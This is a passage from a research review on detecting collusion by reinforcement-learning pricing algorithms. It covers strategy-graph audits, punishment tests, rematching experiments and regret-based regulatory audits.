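A bottleneck can also remain after the collusion it came from is gone. The rematched pairs had an average maximum betweenness of 89, although most of them charged nearly competitive prices, and among the rematched pairs betweenness had almost no correlation with the index (+0.06). A map alone also can't establish whether a bottleneck in an original pair is really a punishment.

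### What the shape of the map leaves out

Eschenbaum and Meylahn present their measures as a screen to help an authority decide what to investigate. They give no cut-off above which a map counts as collusive. A bottleneck might come from an operational constraint, or from an arbitrary response in a state that the sellers rarely met in training, rather than from collusion.

The measures also don't depend on which prices belong to which states. Suppose we swap L and H throughout the forgiving rule, so it becomes "charge L if the last round was LL or HH, otherwise charge H". Now LL leads to itself, HH leads to LL, and the other seven states lead to HH. The map has the same shape as before, with an in-degree of 2, a maximum betweenness of 8 and an average path of 15/9, but the sellers settle on the competitive price. Sellers that had learned to maximise profit wouldn't use this rule, but badly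 trained ones might.

An auditor who has queried the sellers knows their prices, even without knowing costs or demand, and could also compare the price at the attractor with the price at the bottleneck. A punishment should have the lower price, and the bottleneck does under the forgiving rule, but under the swapped rule its price is higher than the attractor's.

Size is a more practical problem. With *m* prices, *n* sellers and a memory of *l* rounds, the number of states is

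$$m^{nl}$$

In the standard simulation, remembering two rounds instead of one would raise the number of states from 225 to 50,625, and adding a third seller would raise it to more than 11 million. Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect real software to condense its history into fewer variables, since it would also have difficulty learning a price for each of 11 million states.

They warn that sampling the states could miss the ones that reveal a bottleneck, but this depends on how the auditor samples. A random query has a 1 in 225 chance of landing on a particular state. But if the auditor follows the arrows from each sampled state until play repeats, even a few starting points will almost certainly lead to a state that lies on 223 return paths. Sampling is much less likely to find an isolated collusive state, such as HH under the unforgiving rule, because no other state leads there.

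The method also assumes that each policy is frozen and always sets the same price in the same state. An authority would have to confirm that the policy it queried is the one the firm uses. If the software keeps learning, the map could be out of date soon after the audit.

### Putting prices on the map

Eschenbaum and Meylahn contrast their approach with Zhou's 2026 preprint, which classifies attractors by price and basin size. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), describes an audit that fits this account.

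The disclosed method gives each attractor an elevation, which compares its average price with the competitive and monopoly prices. It then adds up the elevation above a chosen threshold, weighting each attractor by its basin. One way to write such a score is

$$R = \sum_k \beta_k \max(0,\, e_k - \theta), \qquad e_k = \frac{\bar{p}_k - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the share of states in the basin of attractor *k*, $\bar{p}_k$ is the attractor's average price, and *θ* is the threshold. The elevation $e_k$ is the price version of the collusion index. With a threshold of 0.5, the pairs in the three-price game score as follows:

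| Rules of the two sellers | Maximum betweenness | Score with prices |
|---|---|---|
| Both forgiving | 8 | 0.50 |
| Both forgiving, with L and H swapped | 8 | 0 |
| Both unforgiving | 1 | 0.06 |
| Both always L | 1 | 0 |

The score correctly separates the forgiving rule from its swapped version. It also detects the collusive attractor under the unforgiving rule, but gives it little weight because its basin contains only one of the nine states. This would be reasonable if play were equally likely to start in any state. But two unforgiving sellers already at HH will stay there and charge their buyers the monopoly price every day.

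When the map has several pieces, an auditor can choose between their attractors by following the arrows from the prices the sellers charge now. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's Q-learning sessions, the attractor reached from the final state belonged to the largest piece 97.7 percent of the time, so the choice rarely mattered there. They also report that learning almost never produced permanent punishment, though a human designer could still write a rule that does this in one line of code.

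The score's main drawback is that calculating it requires the competitive and monopoly prices, which depend on costs and demand. Eschenbaum and Meylahn designed their measures for authorities that don't have this information. The two approaches would work well in sequence, with authorities first using the shape of the map to choose the markets where those prices are worth estimating.

A second anonymous disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), proposes using the map to repair sellers. For every state on a high-price attractor, the method changes the seller's action to the one that earns the most in a single round. It leaves the other scores unchanged, then redraws the whole map and repeats until no high-price attractor is left.

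The three-price game shows why the map must be redrawn after a repair. If both sellers are forgiving, the repair changes their response to HH from H to M, the most profitable reply to a rival charging H. Play then goes from HH to MM, from MM to LL, and from LL back to HH. Changing one of the nine rows in each policy has replaced a constant monopoly price with a three-round cycle. The average price over the cycle is M, which is below the monopoly price but still well above the competitive price. The cycle cannot be predicted from the edited row alone.

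### Random demand and separate timing

Real demand varies from day to day, so the same policies can lead from one state to several others. Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, built maps for this case. Two Q-learning sellers offered identical products at one of 11 prices. Demand was low or high with equal probability in each round, and the sellers saw it before setting prices. Each point on the map records the demand and both prices, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 points, each with two outgoing arrows.

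The definition of an attractor now has to allow for chance. Ye defines the long-run outcome as a group of points where play can get from any point to any other, and no arrow leaves the group, so no sequence of demand shocks can take play out once it enters. Mathematicians call this an absorbing strongly connected component.

Within the group, the analyst calculates the share of rounds spent at each point. Suppose both sellers always charge H after a round at LL. After a round at HH, they charge H again if demand is low but L if it is high. If high and low demand are equally likely, half of the rounds at HH lead to LL, and every round at LL leads back to HH. In the long run, LL occurs half as often as HH, so the sellers charge the high price in two thirds of rounds. The analyst can calculate average prices and profits from these shares without simulating the market.

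In Ye's sessions, 99.94 percent of the maps had exactly one absorbing group. With constant demand, the share with a single attractor was about 93 percent. Random demand probably makes a single group more likely because a second arrow gives play another way out of a cycle. Permanent punishment might also be harder to sustain when demand is random, though Ye didn't test this.

Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, used the same method for sellers who couldn't observe demand and instead received a signal from a third party. The points on their map record the signal as well as the prices. The sellers' policies depend on the signal, so an analyst who left it off the map couldn't predict their next prices. Wang and Ye found that patient sellers earned more when the third party revealed nothing than when it revealed everything, which is the opposite of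 what standard theory predicts.

Randomness makes bottlenecks harder to define because play can return from a single price cut by many routes, depending on demand. In one route that Ye describes, a seller cut its price from 4 to 3.5, both sellers then dropped to 1.5 and to 1, and both returned to 4 when demand turned low. A natural substitute for betweenness would be the probability that play passes through a given point before it returns. Eschenbaum and Meylahn have not tested their measures on random policies or on markets with more than two firms.

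The map also depends on when the sellers act. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied how often two sellers changed their prices at the same time. If they never do, each state has two outgoing arrows, one for each seller's price change.

This can undo collusion even if both policies stay the same. Suppose two forgiving sellers see each other's current price, but only one of them, chosen at random, can change its price at a time. Sellers at HH stay there, as before. After a price cut, though, they can never get back to HH, because both would have to raise their prices together. At LL, whichever seller moves first raises its price to H, which leads to HL or LH. In both of those states the rule is to charge L, so the next move either leaves prices as they are or returns them to LL.

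Sellers that learn under such timing can adapt to it. Conjeaud and colleagues found that prices stayed very collusive if each seller could see its rival's current price. But collusion almost disappeared when the sellers acted at different times and each saw only the rival's average price since its own last change. Their maps, drawn from single sessions with four prices, fit this result. When sellers changed prices simultaneously, the map had one high-price attractor and a central state with low prices. When they changed prices at different times and saw only average prices, it had two attractors with little collusion and no central state.

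### When a surrogate is wrong at the bottleneck

A surrogate's mistakes can be especially harmful at a bottleneck. For example, the forgiving rule can be written as a tree that first checks whether the last round was HH and, if it wasn't, checks whether it was LL. Removing the second check leaves "charge H if the last round was HH, otherwise charge L", which is the unforgiving rule.

The shorter tree agrees with the original seller in eight of the nine states and in every round of ordinary play. But if both surrogates lack the second question, one price cut sends them to LL permanently, while the original sellers would have returned to HH two rounds later. If only one surrogate lacks the question and the other is exact, play after a cut alternates between LL and a state in which only the exact surrogate charges H, so it still doesn't return to HH.

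Separate extraction is particularly likely to miss this error because its weights are calculated as if the other agent kept its original policy, which is also why IVIPER missed the alarm button. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weight of LL is only about 0.08, compared with 0.21 for each of the seven states that lead to it. If only one seller charges L at LL by mistake, it loses very little, because its rival soon brings play back to HH. If both surrogates always make the mistake, each loses about 2.29, or 29 times LL's weight.

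The same problem should be even worse in the learned policies, although this is an inference, since Eschenbaum and Meylahn didn't build surrogates. In a typical highly collusive pair, 223 states return to the attractor through the bottleneck, counting the bottleneck itself. If a surrogate charges the wrong price at the bottleneck and play moves to one of those 223 states instead of the attractor, play returns to the bottleneck, where the surrogate repeats the mistake, so play is stuck in a new cycle. Of the 224 possible wrong moves from the bottleneck, at most one would still lead to the attractor.

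A surrogate that charges one price step too little at the bottleneck can be as misleading as one that charges the lowest price available there, and either would have 99.6 percent fidelity over all states.

Pruning may tend to remove the responses that matter most. A small tree uses fewer questions by giving similar states the same response, so it loses rare exceptions first. In a collusive map, few states lead directly back to the high price, so the response at this bottleneck is likely to be one of those exceptions.

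An analyst who can query the original sellers can guard against this by first drawing the sellers' map to find the states with high betweenness. The surrogates should match the sellers exactly in those states, even if this requires an extra question. The analyst should then draw a second map from the finished surrogates and compare it with the first. If the attractors or their basins differ, the surrogates don't describe how the sellers behave together, even if each surrogate has a high fidelity score on its own.

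## Is the punishment in each agent's rules, or only in the pair?

A bottleneck of low prices on a strategy graph looks like punishment, because after one seller cuts its price, both drop to a low price and then raise their prices again. Economists disagree about whether such sellers have learned rules that punish undercutting, or whether two policies that developed together just return to the same prices. A seller that had learned such a rule would punish undercutting in any market, but a pattern that depended on the pair would disappear if its partner were replaced.

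### What counts as a punishment scheme

The idea comes from the theory of repeated games. In the trigger strategy that James Friedman analysed in 1971, each seller charges a high price until anyone departs from it, and then charges the competitive price forever. The threat works if the gain from one cut is no larger than the profit lost afterwards:

$$\pi^D - \pi^C \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(\pi^C - \pi^N)$$

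Here $\pi^D$ is a seller's profit in the round when it cuts its price, $\pi^C$ its profit from keeping the high price, and $\pi^N$ its profit at the competitive price. For two sellers at 1.775 in the standard pricing simulation, cutting the price gains 0.031 in profit, while permanent punishment costs 19 × 0.099, or about 1.9. Cutting would pay only if the discount factor were below about 0.24.

In 1988 Dilip Abreu generalised this to punishments of limited length. His schemes also restart the punishment if a seller refuses to carry it out. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take two requirements from this work. The rule must respond to departures from a set path of prices in a way that makes them unprofitable, and carrying out the threat must be in the punisher's own interest.

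### The case that sellers learn to punish

The impulse-response test in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 paper has four steps:

1. Let both sellers settle, then freeze their policies.
2. For one round, force one seller to charge the price that earns it the most in that round.
3. Let both sellers follow their own policies again and record the prices.
4. Compare the discounted profit of the seller that cut with what it would have earned otherwise.

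The cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases, by an average of 3 to 4 percent of discounted profit. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54, however deep the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which the researchers thought would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. Across their settings, the correlation between the harshness of the response and profits was 0.76.

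High prices can also come from bad learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, tried to separate the two cases. They call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are merely missing a chance to earn more. Their test market had two sellers of identical products with a unit cost of 1, and buyers who would pay up to 2.

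The result depended on how the sellers experimented. Some picked prices at random, as in the standard simulation. Others started with all their scores set far too high, so trying a price lowered its score and they moved on to another. Without memory, the sellers that experimented at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the others settled at much higher prices. The same difference appeared when sellers had a memory but gave almost no weight to the future.

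Patient random experimenters with a memory earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and they responded to forced price cuts by lowering their prices. The optimistic sellers did not respond like this when they had no memory or no patience. High prices and retaliation therefore appeared together under random experimentation, in the conditions where theory allows punishment to work.

Banchio and Mantegazza explain high prices without punishment by what they call spontaneous coupling. They studied sellers without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller updates only the score of the action it has just taken, and the scores for defecting change faster than those for cooperating. The two sellers' scores can then move together in a way that keeps the sellers alternating between cooperation and defection. This happens only if random experimentation is limited.

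The clearest evidence for learned punishment comes from a market small enough that researchers can read each seller's whole policy. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel let two Q-learning sellers choose between the competitive and monopoly prices, so each had only 16 possible policies. In 41 percent of 1,000 sessions, both sellers learned to charge the high price if the last round's prices matched and the low price otherwise. Game theorists call this rule win-stay, lose-shift, and the software in the two coffee shops followed it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful sellers in another simplified market also learned it.

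The timing also supports this explanation. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if the chance that a seller picks its price at random is below about 29 percent, because a rival that often acts at random will trigger the punishment whatever the seller does. In these simulations the chance fell below that level after 12,308 rounds, and the number of pairs using the rule began to grow only then. Here the punishment is in each seller's own table, and two sellers that had learned the rule separately would coordinate immediately.

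den Boer and colleagues nevertheless draw a sceptical conclusion. About 53 percent of the sessions ended in a pair of policies that was not an equilibrium at all, although some of those pairs still had high prices. They also show that strategies without any punishment scheme can produce the same price pattern as the impulse-response test. In the 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, they accept that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but only over periods too long to matter to a firm.

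### Price rises provoke the same reaction

With 15 prices, there are too many possible policies to list and classify. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead ran a series of tests on the 1,024 pairs from their replication, with learning switched off throughout. They first repeated the impulse-response test and got the published pattern. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.303 from a starting level of 1.775. Both sellers returned to their old prices or price cycle in 1,006 pairs.

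They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This gives the rival extra customers, so it has nothing to retaliate against. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price anyway, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as they had after a cut.

Epivent and Lambin (2024) found these price wars first, in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. They also found sellers that settled on an outcome worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from it. In a conference abstract, Lambin calls the apparent punishment spurious and attributes the high prices to simultaneous learning.

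Agents that react to price rises as well as cuts may still be punishing each other, because Friedman's trigger strategy punishes any departure, upwards or downwards. Calvano and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and still classed the behaviour as genuine collusion, though they found it puzzling that trial and error would produce it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the argument is valid in theory, but they think the reaction to price rises shows only that the response carries no information about what set it off.

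There may be a simpler reason for the low prices. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival that chooses at random is about 1.58. Sellers face such a rival early in training, so this is roughly the price they first learn to charge in every state. If a state then stops occurring, its entry in the table may change little after that. A seller that charges 1.775 in the settled state and about 1.58 in almost every other state would respond to any disturbance with a price cut, without having learned to punish. It would also respond to a rival's small price cut by charging even less, as the sellers in the 2020 paper did.

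Another experiment by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports this explanation, although they don't draw the connection. They kept the training at two million rounds and made the price grid finer. The price version of the collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The last two values are close to the index for a price of 1.58, which is 0.24. With 100 prices, each seller has a million scores to learn, so it can try each one only about twice. The sellers on the finest grids probably never moved far from their early default, so their high prices are little evidence of coordination.

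This can't be the whole explanation on the 15-price grid, where the rival's price fell to about 1.47 after a cut, well below 1.58. Some of the response must have developed later in training.

### What the return to high prices shows

Calvano and colleagues saw the recovery after a price war as a sign that sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that two frozen policies on 225 states must end up in an attractor. They found that 914 of their 1,024 maps had only one, so in those pairs play returns to the same prices after any disturbance.

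To see how much of this comes from training, they ran the same test on pairs of sellers with random scores:

| Measure | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per map | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after a forced cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

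Random policies return surprisingly often, so a return alone is poor evidence of a strategy. Training makes policies return faster, more reliably and to higher prices.

However, a map with a single attractor is compatible with punishment. Two sellers with the forgiving rule ("charge H after HH or LL, otherwise L") have such a map, and they punish price cuts. The 2020 paper had already reported that 92 percent of its sessions returned to the settled prices from every state. The audit shows that this return can't prove that the sellers punish, but leaves open whether they do.

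### How the sellers treat other opponents

A seller with a general rule for dealing with rivals should behave sensibly towards a new one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each trained seller with a scripted opponent that followed the trigger strategy. Both started at a cooperative price, so the opponent would have kept that price for as long as the seller did. But 1,577 of the 2,048 sellers (77 percent) undercut the opponent within four rounds and set off permanent punishment.

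They also tried nine scripted opponents, some that punished and some that never reacted. The average price index against them was 0.155, compared with 0.67 against the sellers' own partners. The index ranged only from 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

These results show that the sellers don't adapt to their opponents, as expected from a frozen table that looks back only one round. They are weaker evidence that the sellers don't punish. A seller with the rule "charge 1.775 if we both charged 1.775, otherwise charge the competitive price" clearly punishes departures from 1.775, but if the scripted opponent starts at any other price, the seller treats this as a departure and undercuts it.

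Another test compared each seller's responses with the price that would earn it the most in the current round, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.18 across sellers and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

This test can rule out some punishment rules but not others. The textbook punisher just described would score only about 0.12. A more tolerant rule, which cooperates whenever the rival charged at least 1.775, would score about 0.85, higher than any of the 2,048 trained sellers. The sellers therefore don't follow simple threshold rules, but a trigger tied to one exact pair of prices would produce results much like the audit's.

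Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked that the table was big enough to hold a punishment rule by writing two by hand. Under one, a seller punished its rival for exactly as long as the rival undercut. Under the other, it punished forever, using its own low price as a record that punishment had begun. Both rules worked, and their tables had clean bands of high and low prices, while the prices in the learned tables were scattered. So lack of space doesn't explain the messy policies. With only two prices, sellers often learn a clean rule, which suggests that the difficulty is in learning 225 entries by trial and error.

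### Rematching

Changing a seller's partner is the most direct way to test whether a strategy belongs to the seller or to the pair. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched sellers from different pairs 2,000 times. The average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7.4 percent of the new pairs priced below the competitive level.

Machine-learning researchers had found the same problem outside markets. In 2017 Marc Lanctot and colleagues used the term joint-policy correlation for the way agents that learn together come to rely on one another's behaviour and do badly with partners from another training run. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn rematched sellers that had 20 possible prices in 2022, and explained the breakdown of collusion similarly, saying that the sellers had overfitted to their training partners.

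Rematching shows that coordination belongs to the pair, but sellers that do punish can fail the test too. Suppose there are two rules for the game with the three prices L, M and H:

| Last round | Quick-return rule | Slow-return rule |
|---|---|---|
| HH | H | H |
| LL | H | M |
| MM | L | H |
| Anything else | L | L |

Two quick-return sellers react to a price cut with one round at LL and then go back to HH. Two slow-return sellers go from LL to MM and then to HH. In both pairs, a one-round cut loses money, so the punishment works. But a quick-return seller and a slow-return seller return to high prices by different paths, so when they are paired, any cut sends them to LL and then HM, and they alternate between those two states forever.

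The mixed pair would still stay at HH if it started there. The same is true in the larger market if both sellers come from pairs that had settled on a constant price of 1.775, because both tables prescribe 1.775 in that state. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested rematched sellers whose old pairs had converged to the same price, and the sellers' index was only 0.138. But they averaged over all 225 starting states, so this figure mainly reflects what happens after a disturbance. They conclude that rematched sellers lose the ability to return to the high price, which fits the three-price example.

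A seller that ignores its partner can carry its behaviour to a new one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found that collusion survived rematching when each seller could see only its own last price. Such a seller can respond to its own price cuts but not to a rival's. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that sellers can learn schemes that keep prices high through self-punishment alone, without reacting to the rival. An auditor who checks only whether the software reacts to competitors' prices would miss these schemes.

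### When one cut loses but a longer plan wins

In the impulse-response test, the seller that cuts its price goes back to its old policy in the next round. The cost of the cut therefore depends on that policy as well as on the rival's response.

Suppose a seller always charges H. Its rival charges M if, in the last round, the rival charged H and the seller charged less. Otherwise the rival charges H. If the seller cuts its price to M for one round, its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.410 in that round, then falls to 0.220 in the next, when the seller returns to H and the rival charges M. With a discount factor of 0.95, the seller loses about 0.04 overall. A cut to L loses money too, so the rival's rule seems to deter undercutting.

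A seller that planned ahead could do much better by charging M whenever the rival was about to charge H, and L whenever the rival was about to charge M. Its profit would alternate between 0.410 and 0.310, which is worth about 7 percent more than staying at H. Much of the loss in the one-round test came from the seller's own poor reply to the punishment.

To find the best plan, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used dynamic programming. Once the rival's policy is frozen, its next price *f(s)* depends only on the current state *s*, so the seller faces a fixed environment with 225 states. The value of the best response satisfies

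$$V(s) = \max_p\,\big[\pi(p, f(s)) + \delta\,V(p, f(s))\big]$$

Here *p* is the seller's own price, and the two prices charged in this round form the next state. Solving the equation gives the exact best response, accounting for everything the rival would do in return.

The two tests had opposite results. Cutting the price for one round lost money in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92 percent), with an average gain of 0.035 in the first round and an average loss of 0.208 afterwards. But the best response earned an average of 17.5 percent more than the seller's own policy (median 16.2 percent). Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response to their partner, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. The sellers had learned to avoid a simple price cut but had missed more profitable plans, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because no seller tries those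 plans.

Much of the 17.5 percent gain seems to come from exploiting strange entries in the rival's table. Two sellers that both charge 1.775 earn 0.322 each per round, and 17.5 percent more is about 0.378. Undercutting a rival that stayed at 1.775 forever would earn only 0.353. In a pair like this, a seller could reach 0.378 only by steering its rival into states where the rival's table sets a price above 1.775. This is a rough calculation from averages, and a seller that earns less in an unequal pair would have more to gain. Buyers might not benefit if sellers learned to exploit these entries.

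The results in the 2020 paper were much better. Both sellers played a best response in about half of the sessions, and they gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this test considered one change at a time, and only in states that occur in settled play. If so, the two findings are compatible. Across all states, the average loss in the 2020 paper was 1.8 percent. With a discount factor of 0.95, a plan that gained that much in every round could be worth up to 1.8/0.05 = 36 percent.

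### How far the audit reaches

The sellers in the audit trained for a fixed two million rounds, with the market reset every 10,000, instead of until their policies settled. To see whether this mattered, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule. The one-round cut lost money in all five pairs, and when they paired five sellers with the trigger strategy, four undercut it. But the gain from the best response fell to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to show whether longer training would shrink the gain further, which is the most important gap in the audit.

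Real pricing software may also keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their sellers with learning switched on, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, with somewhat less collusion. A regulator who broke up a pair by making one firm change its software might therefore lower prices only temporarily, though tens of thousands of rounds could be a long time in a market where prices change daily.

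The audit also covers only sellers that store their scores in a table, with one kind of demand and one discount factor. A neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so it might form a general response instead of keeping a separate entry for each state, as a table does.

### Neural networks and electricity markets

Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, trained 100 pairs of neural-network sellers in the standard market. Each seller received a summary of recent prices, consisting of its own price level, the rival's price level, the direction of the rival's last move and how long that move had lasted. This summary had 375 possible values. The seller then chose among six moves, such as matching the rival or undercutting it by one step. Prices settled at an average of 1.646, a price index of 0.38.

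These sellers reacted differently to cuts and rises. When Banerjee forced one seller to cut its price by two steps (0.157) for five rounds, the other lowered its own by about 0.057. After a rise of two steps, it raised its price by about 0.099. Banerjee reads this as punishing cuts and going along with rises, as human cartels are thought to do.

Ordinary competition would look similar, though. In this market, a seller that cared only about the current round would also follow its rival's price changes, by about 0.07 in each direction. The response to the cut was slightly smaller than that, so it isn't evidence of punishment by itself.

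Banerjee's second experiment, which is more informative, added an order book that collects commitments from buyers and gives them for a limited time to a seller that undercuts deeply enough. The seller then keeps some of its customers even if its rival retaliates. New pairs trained with the order book charged 6.2 percent above the competitive price instead of 11.75 percent, which reduced the markup by about 47 percent. When sellers had different costs, the markup fell by about 36 percent. A forced price cut that had lost money before became profitable, mainly because the seller lost less in later rounds.

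This is the best evidence so far that fear of losing profit later helps keep learned prices high. It isn't conclusive, because guaranteed customers also reward a price cut when nobody retaliates. Testing the order book on sellers that ignore future profits would help separate the two effects. Calvano and colleagues also cite work by Frick in which another family of learning algorithms learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning does.

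In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested four power generators that used neural networks to bid in a simulated grid. Each generator could see the market prices but not its rivals' bids. The researchers trained the generators in 18 versions of the market and chose the three that looked most suitable for a collusion test. They then ran three tests on each:

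- **Forced deviation.** One generator switches to whatever bid earns it the most at that moment. The result counts towards collusion if the others bid lower for a while, reduce its profit and then recover.
- **Short sight.** The generators train again with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profits.
- **Repeated best response.** Starting from the learned bids, each generator in turn switches to its most profitable bid for the current round. The result counts towards collusion if the first ones to switch gain at first but end up earning less than before.

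In both versions with low demand, all three tests indicated collusion. In one of these versions, two of the three rivals punished the deviating generator and the third hardly reacted. In the version with medium demand, prices were also well above the competitive level, but none of the tests indicated collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices to bottlenecks in the power lines, which leave some buyers with few suppliers.

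The short-sighted generators did not bid consistently lower, so much of the high price came from the grid itself, even in the two suspicious cases. Their punishments disappeared, but this was partly bound to happen because a generator can't respond to a deviation it can't remember.

Repeated best response also differs from the test Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used. This repeated test shows that everyone would lose if they returned to competition, which is true of almost any pair of sellers with high prices, whether or not they punish. An exact best response would show whether one generator could profit while its rivals kept to their learned policies. The study also did not force any generator to bid higher or rematch generators from different runs, so the doubts about the pricing simulations apply here too.

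### How to read a bottleneck

Eschenbaum and Meylahn based their measures on the idea that a bottleneck is a punishment phase, and there is good evidence for that. In the 2020 paper's example map, play from any unsettled state first moved towards low, similar prices and then back up. A one-round price cut is usually unprofitable, and pairs with stronger bottlenecks tend to charge more, even when all the sellers have the same discount factor.

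The audit supports a different reading, in which the bottleneck is just the point where the routes back meet. In a typical highly collusive pair, almost every route back leads through the bottleneck, so play passes through it after a price rise as well as after a cut. This reading would also explain why rematched pairs can have bottlenecks without high prices.

Each reading could be right about a different stage of learning. While sellers experiment, each randomly raises and lowers its price, and a pair can keep a high price only if it recovers from all of these moves. A simple way to do this is to take the same route back each time. If that route passes through low prices, it also makes a simple price cut unprofitable. The route would then deter undercutting, even though sellers also follow it after price increases. No study has yet tracked bottlenecks through training to see whether they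 form in this way.

An auditor with access to both frozen policies can test a bottleneck directly. The 450 answers that produce the map also show what happens after every possible one-round price cut or rise by either seller. If prices pass through low levels only after cuts, the evidence of punishment is much stronger. With estimates of cost and demand, the auditor can also calculate the loss from each cut and the gain from the exact best response.

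A surrogate for one seller can accurately describe its response, for example as "charge 1.775 if we both did, otherwise charge about 1.5". Calling this rule a punishment is also a claim about the seller's rival, because the same response might greatly reduce one rival's profit but leave another with a profitable way around it.

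## When is it enough to test one agent at a time?

An auditor has to study two sellers together to show whether a low price works as a punishment. One seller's records can be enough to show that it is giving up profit, and researchers have based a formal test on this that doesn't examine the rivals' software. If every seller in a simple market passes the test, prices must end up close to the competitive level. The test is much less informative if only one seller is tested or if the auditor is unsure of the seller's costs.

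### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed auditing the data that a pricing algorithm logs while a firm is using it. They treat a seller as non-collusive if it comes close to charging the best price given what its competitors charge. The auditor looks for a replacement rule *σ* that would have earned the seller more, such as "whenever you charged 1.925, charge 1.66 instead". For a seller with unit cost *c*, the average gain over *T* rounds is

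$$R(\sigma,c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p^t)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p^t))-(p^t-c)\,x^t(p^t)\Big]$$

where $p^t$ is the price in round *t* and $x^t(p)$ is the quantity the seller would have sold in that round at price *p*, with its competitors' prices unchanged. The seller's calibrated regret is the gain from the best replacement rule.

In the standard pricing simulation, two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 1.925 each earn about 0.337 per round. If one charged 1.66 while the other kept its price at 1.925, the first would earn about 0.412 that round. Its regret for charging the monopoly price is therefore about 0.074 per round, or 22 percent of its profit.

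| Both sellers charge | Profit | Best price for that round | Profit at that price | Regret | Unit cost that would justify the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 1.60 | 0.353 | 0.031 | 1.35 |
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 1.66 | 0.412 | 0.074 | 1.53 |

A colluding seller fails the audit because the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. In reality the rival might retaliate against a price cut, which may be why the seller doesn't make one. The audit deliberately leaves out retaliation so that a seller can't justify a high price by pointing to the punishment it avoided. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso included retaliation when they calculated the exact best response.

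The audit also fails sellers whose prices are high because they learned badly. It can't distinguish them from sellers that punish, though this may not matter to a regulator mainly concerned with what buyers pay.

The best argument for testing sellers one at a time is that when both sellers in a duopoly pass, meaning that their calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their average price converges to the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier results that show this. Known algorithms can shrink a seller's calibrated regret to zero whatever the other sellers do, so a firm that fails can't blame its rivals. The regulator doesn't need a strategy graph or access to anyone's code.

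Hartline and colleagues prefer records from actual use to laboratory tests. A regulator can try only a few of the situations that pricing software will meet, and a firm could hide the situations in which its software colludes, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests. But the audit covers only one run of the software and gives little information about its policy. Two sellers with the unforgiving rule, which charges H only after HH, would pass if they started at LL but fail if they started at HH, whereas a readable model of either seller would show the rule itself.

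### Why one fixed price is the wrong comparison

A simpler but weaker test compares the seller's profit with what it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Economists call the difference best-in-hindsight regret. Hartline and colleagues give an example of colluding sellers passing this test.

Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random number between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, so it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

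The first seller earns about 0.178 per buyer. It would have earned 0.177 by always charging the best fixed price, about 0.52, so it passes the weaker test. But if it had charged 0.60 each time it charged 0.66, its profit from those buyers, averaged over all buyers, would have risen from 0.158 to 0.171. Calibrated regret measures this gain because it allows a separate replacement for each price.

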